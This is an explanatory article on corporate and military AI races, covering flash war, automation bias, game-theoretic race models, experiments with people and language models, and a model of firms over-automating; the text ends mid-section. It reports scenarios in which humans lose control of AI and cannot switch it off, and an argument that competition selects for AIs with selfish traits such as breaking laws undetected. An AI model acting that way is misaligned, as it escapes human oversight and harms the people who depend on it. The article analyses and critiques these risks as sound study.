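# Corporate and military AI races as causes of automation and flash war

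## What the 2023 overview argues about corporate and military AI races

An AI race is a competition in which states or firms feel they must build and deploy artificial intelligence quickly to keep up with rivals. The worry is that competitors hand machines work and decisions that each would rather leave to humans. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, describe the military and commercial versions of this worry in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They wrote it for a general audience and paired its arguments with fictional stories.

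The paper sorts catastrophic risks by cause. Malicious use covers people who intend harm, such as terrorists who design a pathogen with an AI's help. Organizational risks are accidents inside the institutions that build and run AI, and rogue AIs are systems that their makers cannot control. The paper calls the remaining cause, the AI race, environmental or structural because the situation pushes each competitor towards a bad outcome even if none of them wants it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a failure to coordinate and stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could not recover.

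### The concepts underneath

A collective action problem is a situation in which choices that suit each actor leave all of them worse off. Emissions are a common example, since each company gains by polluting but the resulting climate change affects everyone. The prisoner's dilemma is the starkest two-player version. Suppose each of two states ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as automating alone, both holding back, both automating, and holding back alone. Each state does better by automating, whatever its rival does. So both automate and get their third choice, even though both would have preferred the outcome in which they both held back.

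That ranking is an assumption, and it affects what would be enough to stop the race. The commanders in the overview's war story would prefer that everyone automate less, but they do not trust their adversaries to refrain. This fits a prisoner's dilemma, but it fits equally well a milder game in which each side would hold back if it could be sure the other would too. In the milder game, a credible way to check on the rival would be enough to stop the race. Hendrycks and colleagues do not distinguish between the two games.

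Military writers describe human control over an automated process in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop can only veto, and out of the loop means that nobody can step in in time. Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes two cases from the 2003 invasion of Iraq in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In the first, a US Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The battery needed a person's approval to fire, and the operator gave it. Nine days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. It was in auto-fire mode, in which switching it to "ready" amounted to an order to shoot, and the operator either did not know this or forgot it.

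Army investigators traced the first shoot-down to a culture of "trusting the system without question". This is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there is reason to doubt it. Human approval can therefore be a formality, which complicates any account that treats having a human in the loop as a safe starting point that militaries are moving away from. Scharre still sees a role for people, because the crews could halt the batteries once they saw what had gone wrong, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have gone on firing at friendly aircraft.

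### The military argument

The argument starts with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Leaders hesitate to send troops to die, and public support for a war tends to fall as casualties mount. A state that fights with machines avoids much of this political pressure. Remotely piloted drones already offer the same advantage, but they need operators and the enemy can jam their radio links, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect autonomy to extend the advantage to much larger forces. This argument is most convincing when a strong state attacks a weak one. An equally strong opponent can still hit the attacker's cities with missiles, so the attacker's leaders would again face political pressure over casualties.

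The overview also argues that AI could make cyberattacks more tempting by helping attackers hide their identity. In 2015 a Russian military unit broke into Ukraine's power grid and cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people for several hours. According to the overview, attacks that do physical damage have been rare because they count as acts of war and invite a full military response. Attackers who can hide their identity have less reason to fear that response. A state that has been attacked may also strike back at the wrong country and draw it into the conflict. The overview concedes that AI might help defenders more than attackers, which would greatly weaken this part of the argument.

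The argument centres on speed. Sensors now give commanders more information than people can process. AI sorts it and speeds up decisions, which speeds up the fighting and makes it even harder for people to keep pace without AI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that at some point humans will no longer be able to assess the battlefield and will have to cede decisions to machines. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, has asked how the United States should respond if competitors "go to Terminators" that decide badly but faster. Scharre repeated the question in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast.

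Armed forces have not always acted as this argument predicts. In a talk on his book *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) described a US Navy missile of the 1980s, a version of the Tomahawk, that could fly a search pattern over the horizon and hunt for Soviet ships by itself. The Navy retired it in the 1990s, partly because officers saw little sense in firing an expensive missile without knowing where the enemy was. The Navy also shelved the X-47B, an experimental stealth drone that could land on an aircraft carrier unaided, and Scharre blames naval pilots who did not want it. Reusable drones remove the first obstacle because they can return if they find no target. The second obstacle is resistance within the Navy, which might end quickly after a lost battle.

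To explain how a war could start, the argument relies on both speed and automatic retaliation, a counter-attack that a machine launches under a standing rule with no human decision at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues cite MonsterMind, a US cyber-defence program that leaked in 2014, as a sign that governments are willing to automate retaliation. If several states adopt such rules, a false alarm in one of them triggers a real attack, which the other side's machines then answer. An error alone has then caused escalation, a step up in the intensity or scope of a conflict.

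A spiral of this kind keeps growing only if each full round of responses produces a net increase, a condition the 2023 overview does not state. *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015), a Defense One essay by Alexander Velez-Green, then a research intern at CNAS, describes an example from Amazon. Two sellers let programs set their prices for a textbook on fly genetics. One program charged 1.27059 times the competing price, and the other charged 0.9983 times the first program's price, so each full round raised the price by about 27 percent. By 18 April 2011 the book cost more than 23.6 million dollars. Reaching that price from 50 dollars would take about 55 rounds.

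The same arithmetic applies to retaliation. If one side answers each attack with *a* times its force and the other with *b* times, the exchange grows when *a* × *b* is greater than 1 and dies away when it is less. So automatic retaliation produces a runaway war only if the two sides' rules, combined, amplify attacks. That could easily happen. In a scenario described by Velez-Green, two countries' cyber defences hack back at each other until the volume of attacks crosses a preset red line, and the defences then start attacking new networks. People who notice in time also face a prisoner's dilemma, because the country that stops first is exposed to attacks from the other. But a state could also write rules that retaliate at half strength, or only once, and the argument includes no reason why it would never do so.

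A fleet of identical weapons may also make the same mistake at the same moment, which thousands of soldiers will hardly ever do, as Scharre observes in the CNAS report. One flaw could therefore set off many false engagements at once, and the enemy would have trouble recognizing them as an accident.

The last step is what Hendrycks and colleagues call a flash war, a spiral of automated attack and counter-attack that happens too quickly for humans to step in. They model it on the stock market's flash crash of 2010 and contrast it with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. Regulators can halt trading in a market, but war, as Scharre puts it, has no referee to call time-out.

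Yet Scharre, the writer most associated with the idea of a flash war, doubts the physical version. Ships, aircraft and ground vehicles take time to move, so people could probably begin to react if robots started shooting at each other. He called a flash war at that level "probably not that plausible" and worried instead about cyberspace, where thousands of exchanges can occur in the time a person needs to read one alert. His argument does not rule out a slower danger, in which people have minutes or hours to react but still cannot work out what their own systems have done.

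The 2023 overview also argues that automation weakens a legal restraint on commanders. They sometimes gain by ignoring the laws of war, and fear of prosecution restrains them, but automation lets them blame a violation on a malfunction. New weapons also make it harder to predict who would win a war. A middling power that adopts AI well might overtake a richer one that adopts it badly, and nobody has yet fought a largely automated war, so a government may attack in the false belief that it will win. Both points would hold even if no flash war ever occurred. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their nation may also take risks that seem irrational to outsiders. The overview gives the hypothetical example of leaders who accept a 10 percent risk of human extinction because holding back would mean a 99 percent chance of defeat.

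### Where the term "flash war" comes from

Scharre titled Part IV of *Army of None* (2018) "Flash War". He used the phrase again that September in his Foreign Policy article *A Million Mistakes a Second*, alongside "battlefield singularity", a term Chinese military academics had coined for the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions.

The phrase "flash war" is older, though. Velez-Green's essay of April 2015 uses it, in quotation marks and with the flash crash as its model. *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* uses it for the worst outcome of many autonomous systems malfunctioning together. Defense One ran that essay the same week, while diplomats met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. CNAS, Scharre's think tank, lists both essays among its publications, so the term was evidently in use there three years before his book.

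The term "flash war" still has no fixed meaning. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), opened an article in the military journal *PRISM* with an imaginary flash war of May 2024, in which US and Chinese leaders authorize a limited nuclear exchange and afterwards cannot say what caused it. Neither side in the story had deployed fully autonomous weapons, and people make the decision to use nuclear weapons without understanding their situation. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an exchange in which machines retaliate.

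### The corporate argument

Hendrycks and colleagues begin their discussion of corporate races with safety. Thorough testing takes time, and they argue that the delay lets less scrupulous rivals take the market, so even firms that want to be careful are pushed to hurry. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered Bing search in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a race was starting that day. Within weeks the chatbot had threatened users. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, had written in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things the company could fix later.

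The overview supports this argument with examples of industrial disasters. Ford, losing customers to imported cars, rushed the Pinto from design to production in 25 months and put the fuel tank near the rear bumper, where it could explode in a collision. Boeing rushed out the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus, without enough testing of its new flight-control system or enough pilot training on it, and 346 people died in two crashes. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a Union Carbide subsidiary, leaked toxic gas after the company had cut spending on maintenance and staff training as profits fell. The gas killed thousands of people and injured up to half a million.

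Such cases show that companies under pressure sometimes neglect known dangers, and that the courts may act only after people have died. They don't show how often competition has this effect, because they were chosen for how they ended, and many firms with equally fierce rivals had no such disaster. Some of the history is also disputed. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued in 1991 that the Pinto was about as safe as other small cars of its day, and Union Carbide has long blamed the Bhopal leak on sabotage by an employee. Bhopal also involved a declining business saving money rather than racing to market. The 737 MAX fits best, since Boeing set its timetable in response to a rival's product. The paper's own chapter on organizational risks includes disasters that competition doesn't explain well. The Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, when the space race had largely faded, and Chernobyl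 was a state project with no competitor.

The overview also argues that a firm that refuses to use AI will be outcompeted, like a clothing company that kept its manual looms. Earlier machines made workers more productive, but an AI able to do everything a person can do would replace them. Unlike an employee, it could work around the clock, and its owner could run many copies at once. This could cause mass unemployment and leave people dependent on whoever owns the systems.

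The overview argues that companies will automate decisions as well as tasks. As business grows faster and more complicated, managers will give up one function after another because the machine is quicker and letting it decide is convenient. This step has less support than the others. The loom comparison shows why a company would automate its weaving but gives little reason why it would automate its board. The argument relies mainly on speed again, on the idea that people who supervise fast systems slow them down.

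Research on AI is a special case because automating it would accelerate everything else. The authors ask the reader to imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, which would nominally equal the labour of a million researchers. They conclude that decades of progress might take a few months. That follows if research is limited by thinking, but if it is limited by experiments and the computers to run them, the copies would spend much of their time waiting.

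The end result is dependence on AI, which the overview calls enfeeblement. This can happen without a violent takeover. People stop learning skills that machines have made worthless, and eventually nobody remembers how to run things without the machines. Switching the systems off then becomes as impractical as switching off a power grid.

### Two stories and the loop they share

The overview illustrates each half of its argument with a short fictional story. In "Automated Warfare", officers ask AIs for advice and find it reliably better than their own. A new weapon then makes surprise attacks faster and stealthier. Commanders fear they could not respond in time, so they reluctantly give machines more and more control over retaliation, and their adversaries do the same. One day a system mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates instantly. This sets off waves of automated retaliation, and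 the war ends before anyone knows how it started.

In "Autonomous Economy", humans lose control gradually rather than in a single day. People delegate the drafting of emails to AIs, then the work of whole departments, and competitors copy them to survive. As AIs increasingly deal with other AIs, business moves too fast for humans to follow, so companies give up still more control. People lose their skills and grow attached to artificial companions, and some campaign for AIs to have rights. By the time the systems begin to do harm, turning them off is almost impossible.

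The same loop drives both the corporate and military scenarios. Machines act faster than people, so whoever waits for human approval loses time to a rival who does not. Competitors therefore remove the approval step, which speeds everything up and makes the next human check the slowest part. Nobody in either scenario chooses the final state, but each step looks sensible to the person who takes it.

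The loop stops wherever a human check helps more than the delay hurts. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a soldier can act on an order as vague as "use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war", and he is unsure that an AI would understand the consequences in the same way. In the overview's war story, humans lack this advantage because the AIs already make better decisions than the officers. People also have no time to reconsider during a war that lasts minutes, whereas they have repeated chances to notice and object when an economy drifts into dependence over many years.

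Hendrycks and colleagues also treat competition as a form of natural selection acting on the AIs themselves. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, they hold that selection operates wherever individuals vary, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. AI systems vary, developers build new models on successful old ones, and customers adopt some far more than others. They argue that selection often rewards selfishness, so AIs may come to have selfish traits, which they define as traits that expand the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. A system under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one under the rule "never break the law", and may win customers from it. An AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a person, so part of the conclusion is true by definition. One objection is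 that developers choose which systems to build, which makes the process more like breeding than natural selection. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that companies choose under threat of ruin. They cite OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and took on a profit-making structure in 2019 when it needed money to keep up with richer rivals. But what a market rewards depends on its customers and its laws. If buyers shun deceptive systems and regulators fine their makers, selection favors honest systems instead, and Hendrycks and colleagues assume that such a change is possible when they call for safety regulation.

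### Six claims

The overview's account can be divided into six claims, three about war and three about business, and some could be true even if others are false. A flash war, as the overview describes it, requires all three military claims to be true at once, whereas each corporate claim would matter on its own.

1. Speed forces delegation. As combat gets faster, armed forces that wait for human approval lose to those that do not, and so all of them hand decisions to machines.
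2. Automatic retaliation spreads errors. When machines on both sides answer attacks under standing rules, a single false alarm can turn into a real exchange of fire.
3. People cannot step in. The exchange moves too fast for anyone to understand it and stop it before the damage is done.
4. Non-adopters lose. Firms that keep human workers where AI is cheaper or better go under, or give in and automate.
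5. Management follows labour. Once machines do the work, companies let them make the decisions too, because human managers have become the slow part.
6. Dependence is hard to reverse. After people have lost the skills and built their lives around the systems, they can no longer take control back at a price they would be willing to pay.

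## Game models of racing and laboratory tests of them

Whether competition pushes rivals into outcomes nobody wants depends on what the rivals stand to gain and lose. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, leaders prefer a 10 percent risk of extinction to a 99 percent chance of defeat. The 10 percent could be the chance of losing control over weaponized superhuman AIs, or of leaking a deadly pathogen from automated bioweapons research. Besides these two percentages, the choice depends on what the rival does and on how much worse than defeat the leaders think extinction would be.

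### The 10 percent gamble as a game

Suppose two states each decide whether to automate their forces. Victory is worth 1, defeat 0, and catastrophe *E*, a negative number. If neither automates, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. Each state that automates adds an independent 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that strikes both. The 10 and 99 percent figures come from the overview, and the other numbers are illustrative.

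A state that automates alone avoids catastrophe 90 percent of the time and, when it does, wins 99 percent of the time, so its chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. Its rival wins with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. If both automate, they avoid catastrophe 81 percent of the time and then have even chances of winning. The table gives the payoff to the state choosing the row.

| | Rival holds back | Rival automates |
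|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.5 | 0.009 + 0.1*E* |
| Automate | 0.891 + 0.1*E* | 0.405 + 0.19*E* |

Against a rival that holds back, automating pays if 0.891 + 0.1*E* is more than 0.5, which means *E* above −3.91. Against a rival that automates, it pays if 0.405 + 0.19*E* is more than 0.009 + 0.1*E*, which means *E* above −4.4. That leaves three cases:

- If *E* is above −3.91, automating is best whatever the rival does, although both states would prefer mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
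- If *E* is between −4.4 and −3.91, each state does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint and mutual automation are both stable.
- If *E* is below −4.4, holding back is best whatever the rival does.

So leaders take the gamble only if the loss in value from defeat to extinction is, for them, less than about four times the loss from victory to defeat. Leaders who expect defeat to destroy their nation would put *E* close to 0 and automate, but those who expect their country to survive a defeat, as most defeated countries have, might put *E* at −100 and would then not automate even if their rival had.

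Smaller risks are harder to resist. If automating carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 10, the thresholds would move to about −48.0 and −48.5. History offers little evidence of where real leaders would fall relative to these thresholds. The overview cites John F. Kennedy's reported estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". This suggests that leaders sometimes take enormous risks, though a nuclear war in 1962 might not have caused extinction.

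### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety level, builds its AI first. The AI works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

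Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. On this scale, the thresholds in the two-state example correspond to an enmity of about 0.2, so even fairly mild hostility would be enough to create a prisoner's dilemma there.

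Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. The result depends on what the teams know:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** All teams choose the same safety level, *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*. Adding teams lowers safety because a team's own recklessness hurts it only if it would have won anyway, which becomes less likely as the field grows.
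- **Each team knows only its own capability.** Weak teams take risks to make up for their weakness, and strong teams are more careful.
- **Everyone knows everything.** The leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, *Δ*. To overtake, the runner-up would have to lower its safety to *s* − *Δ*, which is also what winning would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the leader cannot afford to be any safer than that. A close race is dangerous however capable the teams are.

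When *μ* = 1, dropping all precautions gains a team as much as the largest possible difference in capability, and the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

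In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and more teams and more enmity both increase it. As an exception, Armstrong and colleagues note that adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. At *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

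In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager compared races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. They found that publishing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the rivals are. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less fiercely, while those who learn that they are close take more risks.

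Both models leave out time. Teams choose their safety once and cannot respond if a rival starts cutting corners.

### Whether a shared catastrophe holds racers back

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that no danger, however large, would be enough to make everybody stop racing. In the model, two players decide when to deploy an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all the mental work that people can. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, with probability *π*, gets a safe system worth *V*. Otherwise the system ruins both players, and each loses *D*. In the simplest version, the second player gains nothing from a safe system but still loses *D* if the system is ruinous.

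The leader therefore expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. The ruin term is the same for both, so leading beats following whenever *V* is more than *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and ruin costs each player 100. A player then prefers leading to following if the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment is worth its risks to that player only if the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". If ruin cost 1,000 instead, the upper threshold would rise to 262.5 and the lower one would stay at 12.5.

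Players who trust their own safety work more than their rival's have a further reason to deploy first. If a player puts its own chance of building a safe system at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, beating the rival is worth an extra 10, a tenth of the loss from ruin. That offsets the whole loss from deploying, so the player would deploy even a system with no economic value.

The cancellation comes from comparing only two options, deploying and letting the rival deploy, and leaving out the possibility that neither side deploys. Tan defends this omission by arguing that the race has already begun and each side can assume the other will accelerate. He contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice before a race starts, in which restraint becomes stable once the danger outweighs the advantage of going first.

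The two-state example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the 10 percent risk arises as soon as either state automates and does not grow if the other follows. A state facing an automated rival then gets 0.45 + 0.1*E* by automating and 0.009 + 0.1*E* by holding back. *E* adds the same amount to both payoffs, so the state automates however terrible extinction would be. But a state whose rival holds back gets 0.891 + 0.1*E* by automating and 0.5 by holding back, so it prefers restraint if *E* is below −3.91. If leaders dread extinction enough, mutual restraint and mutual automation are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other.

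Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find a similar division when rivals can observe and respond to each other. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a standstill (0) to full speed (1). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk stays constant or grows with distance above the threshold. Each unit of progress raises a firm's own profits by *α* and lowers its rival's by a smaller amount, *β*.

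The firms can race at full speed or pace, which means advancing to the threshold and then keeping level with it as it moves. Their choice depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would harm the firms as much as the danger they would face in a race.

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race. The danger is smaller than the extra growth that both get from racing together.
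- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps going. Pacing is stable.
- Between the two values, racing and pacing are both stable.

One of their worked cases has *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, so both firms would earn more by pacing. But if a firm has a small lead and its rival is sure to keep racing, the firm earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profits by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races for a gain of about 1.5 percent.

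Firms already past the threshold may pause completely. If they are level with each other and not too far above it, they stop until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race on, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. A leader may also pause to let its rival draw level, and then both pace.

In this model, firms can sustain permanent pacing whenever both would earn more from it than from racing. This result is much more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma because each firm can respond when the other speeds up. But the firms consider only their own lost profits, so when the danger is low, both prefer to race, even if it might harm everyone else. They also know exactly where the safety threshold lies, which no real developer does.

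Pacing also depends on whether firms can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which a firm's internal progress shows only when it deploys a product some time later. A firm can then race in secret and build up a lead before its rival reacts, so at intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Seeing how fast a rival is moving lets a firm respond when the rival breaks a tacit agreement. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous is about a different kind of information. Learning how capable a rival is can convince a team that it must take risks to win.

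### How much speed competition adds

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three labs' progress from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule that fixes the share of computing power each lab spends on making its AI more capable. The rule is set to maximise the labs' joint returns, so it ignores losses to everyone else.

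The three labs race for two reasons. Each lab weighs only its own loss from a catastrophe, even though a catastrophe would destroy the prospects of all three. Each also wants to arrive first, because a head start improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan measures both effects by how much another month of delay must cut the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk of catastrophe, for the labs to accept it. Under the common rule, the cut must be at least 0.0025. If each lab decides for itself but gains nothing by arriving first, the minimum rises to 0.0075. When the labs also compete for the prize, it rises to 0.083.

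| Case | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 30 | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 14.6 | 81% |

If only one lab adopts the slow pace, the chance of catastrophe falls about a quarter as much as it does under the common rule. The lab's rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent.

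These figures come from assumptions rather than measurements. The 18 months and the 75 percent are from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The speed of the race is therefore an input to the model, which calculates how much slower the labs would go if they acted together. If the race took less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would make the labs choose to spend half their computing power on research. To take 69 months, the labs would have to spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on capability research, which is close to a halt.

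It is also uncertain how much of the added risk comes from the contest. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it when the labs already count the full danger of their own research closes only 39 percent. With a starting risk of 25 percent instead of 75, the figures are 69 and 20 percent. Each lab also sets its research share only once, so the labs cannot respond to each other's choices over time, which is what makes pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

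### People and language models in a race game

The players in all these models calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired real people instead, and analysed the later moves of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe move took a player 1 step forward and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also immediately earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, compared with 1.0 and 0.6 for a safe move.

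The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which move would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. The winner then risked losing everything, including the points from earlier rounds. That risk rose in proportion to the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if all of them had been.

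The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent played unsafe about as often as people facing a maximum of 60 percent. A separate test of each person's willingness to take risks did not predict how they played.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and findings from such a search are weaker evidence. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. The odds of an unsafe move were roughly 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one, and a safe move by the rival made a switch to safe play more likely. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that players who were behind took more risks. The estimate only just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made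 an unsafe move, the estimates point slightly in the opposite direction.

The rules also reward taking a small risk. In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always play safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins outright, with at most a 10 percent risk of losing everything, and can expect about 99 points or more. Frequent unsafe play is therefore poor evidence that people are reckless. The game also doesn't include a shared catastrophe. Only the winner can suffer the setback, which makes the game more like a firm risking its own product than two states risking extinction.

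A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, people had played unsafe 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did so 22 and 33 percent of the time, and three Google Gemini models between 73 and 83 percent.

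Players with similar averages can behave differently. People varied widely at every level of risk, while most models kept to a narrow range. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe on nearly every move when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, so it responded to risk far more sharply than people did. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next move for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, but it hardly helped to predict GPT-5-nano's.

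The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. These results do not clearly support the idea that more competitors means more danger, but the payoffs changed along with the number of players, so the races did not isolate the effect of adding competitors.

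A model can make legal moves without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The test does not show how well the seven other models understood the game.

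The researchers' prompts described a company's executive to the models at one of six levels of appetite for risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. An organisation that let such a model set its pace could therefore race cautiously or recklessly depending on a sentence in the prompt.

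### Whether AI competition is a race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, did not think that a race to AGI was under way. They hold that a race needs a finishing line. Countries compete to grow their economies, for example, but they are not in a GDP race, because nobody can win one. AI competition would have a finishing line if some system gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. They question whether the first AGI would give its owner that much power, since the losers might catch up in time.

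Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma used to justify racing. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and that the prize may be smaller than advocates expect. Racing might make sense against a rival that was certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, and a country's own choices affect what its rival does.

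Calling the competition a race may itself do harm. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the race between the superpowers as a narrative that has taken hold in the United States, while China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They warn that Washington, in its determination to win such a race, could provoke one.

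Competitors can race without a finishing line, as long as they feel they must keep up. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no final prize, but the firms still race forever when the danger is low. Many of those involved in AI do feel this pressure. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen even without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

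The objection is strongest against Tan's model, in which the loser gets nothing, and against confident claims about what China intends. It is weaker for companies, some of whose leaders have announced a race themselves. But where racing and restraint are both stable outcomes, a government that wrongly thinks its rival is racing will start to race, and the rival then has good reason to do the same.

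## An economic model of firms that automate too much

A firm can replace its workers with AI without being in a race to reach some goal first. The overview claims that competition will push ordinary companies to do this, and the closest formal version of that claim is *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas. In their model, competing firms over-automate, meaning they automate more than would be best for them as a group.

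Firms in the model automate too much because workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings on wages, but the worker then spends less at every firm, so most of the lost sales fall on rivals. Rivals' lost sales are an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on others.

### How the trap works

Suppose *N* identical firms sell to the same customers, and an AI can do each task as well as a worker. Each firm decides what share of its tasks to automate. Besides *N*, the decision depends on three quantities:

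- The saving per task, *s*, is the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- The integration cost, *k*, measures how quickly automation gets harder. A firm that has automated a share *α* of its tasks pays *kα* to automate the next one.
- The lost demand, *ℓ*, is the spending that disappears from the sector when a firm replaces one worker. It equals the share of income that workers spend in the sector, times the share of lost wages that they do not recover through new jobs or benefits, times the wage.

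Firms divide customers' spending equally, so a firm that automates one more task saves *s*, loses *ℓ*/*N* in sales and pays *kα*. It keeps automating until the saving only just covers the lost sales and the cost, at *α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*. If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss *ℓ* and stop at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The gap is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of firms.

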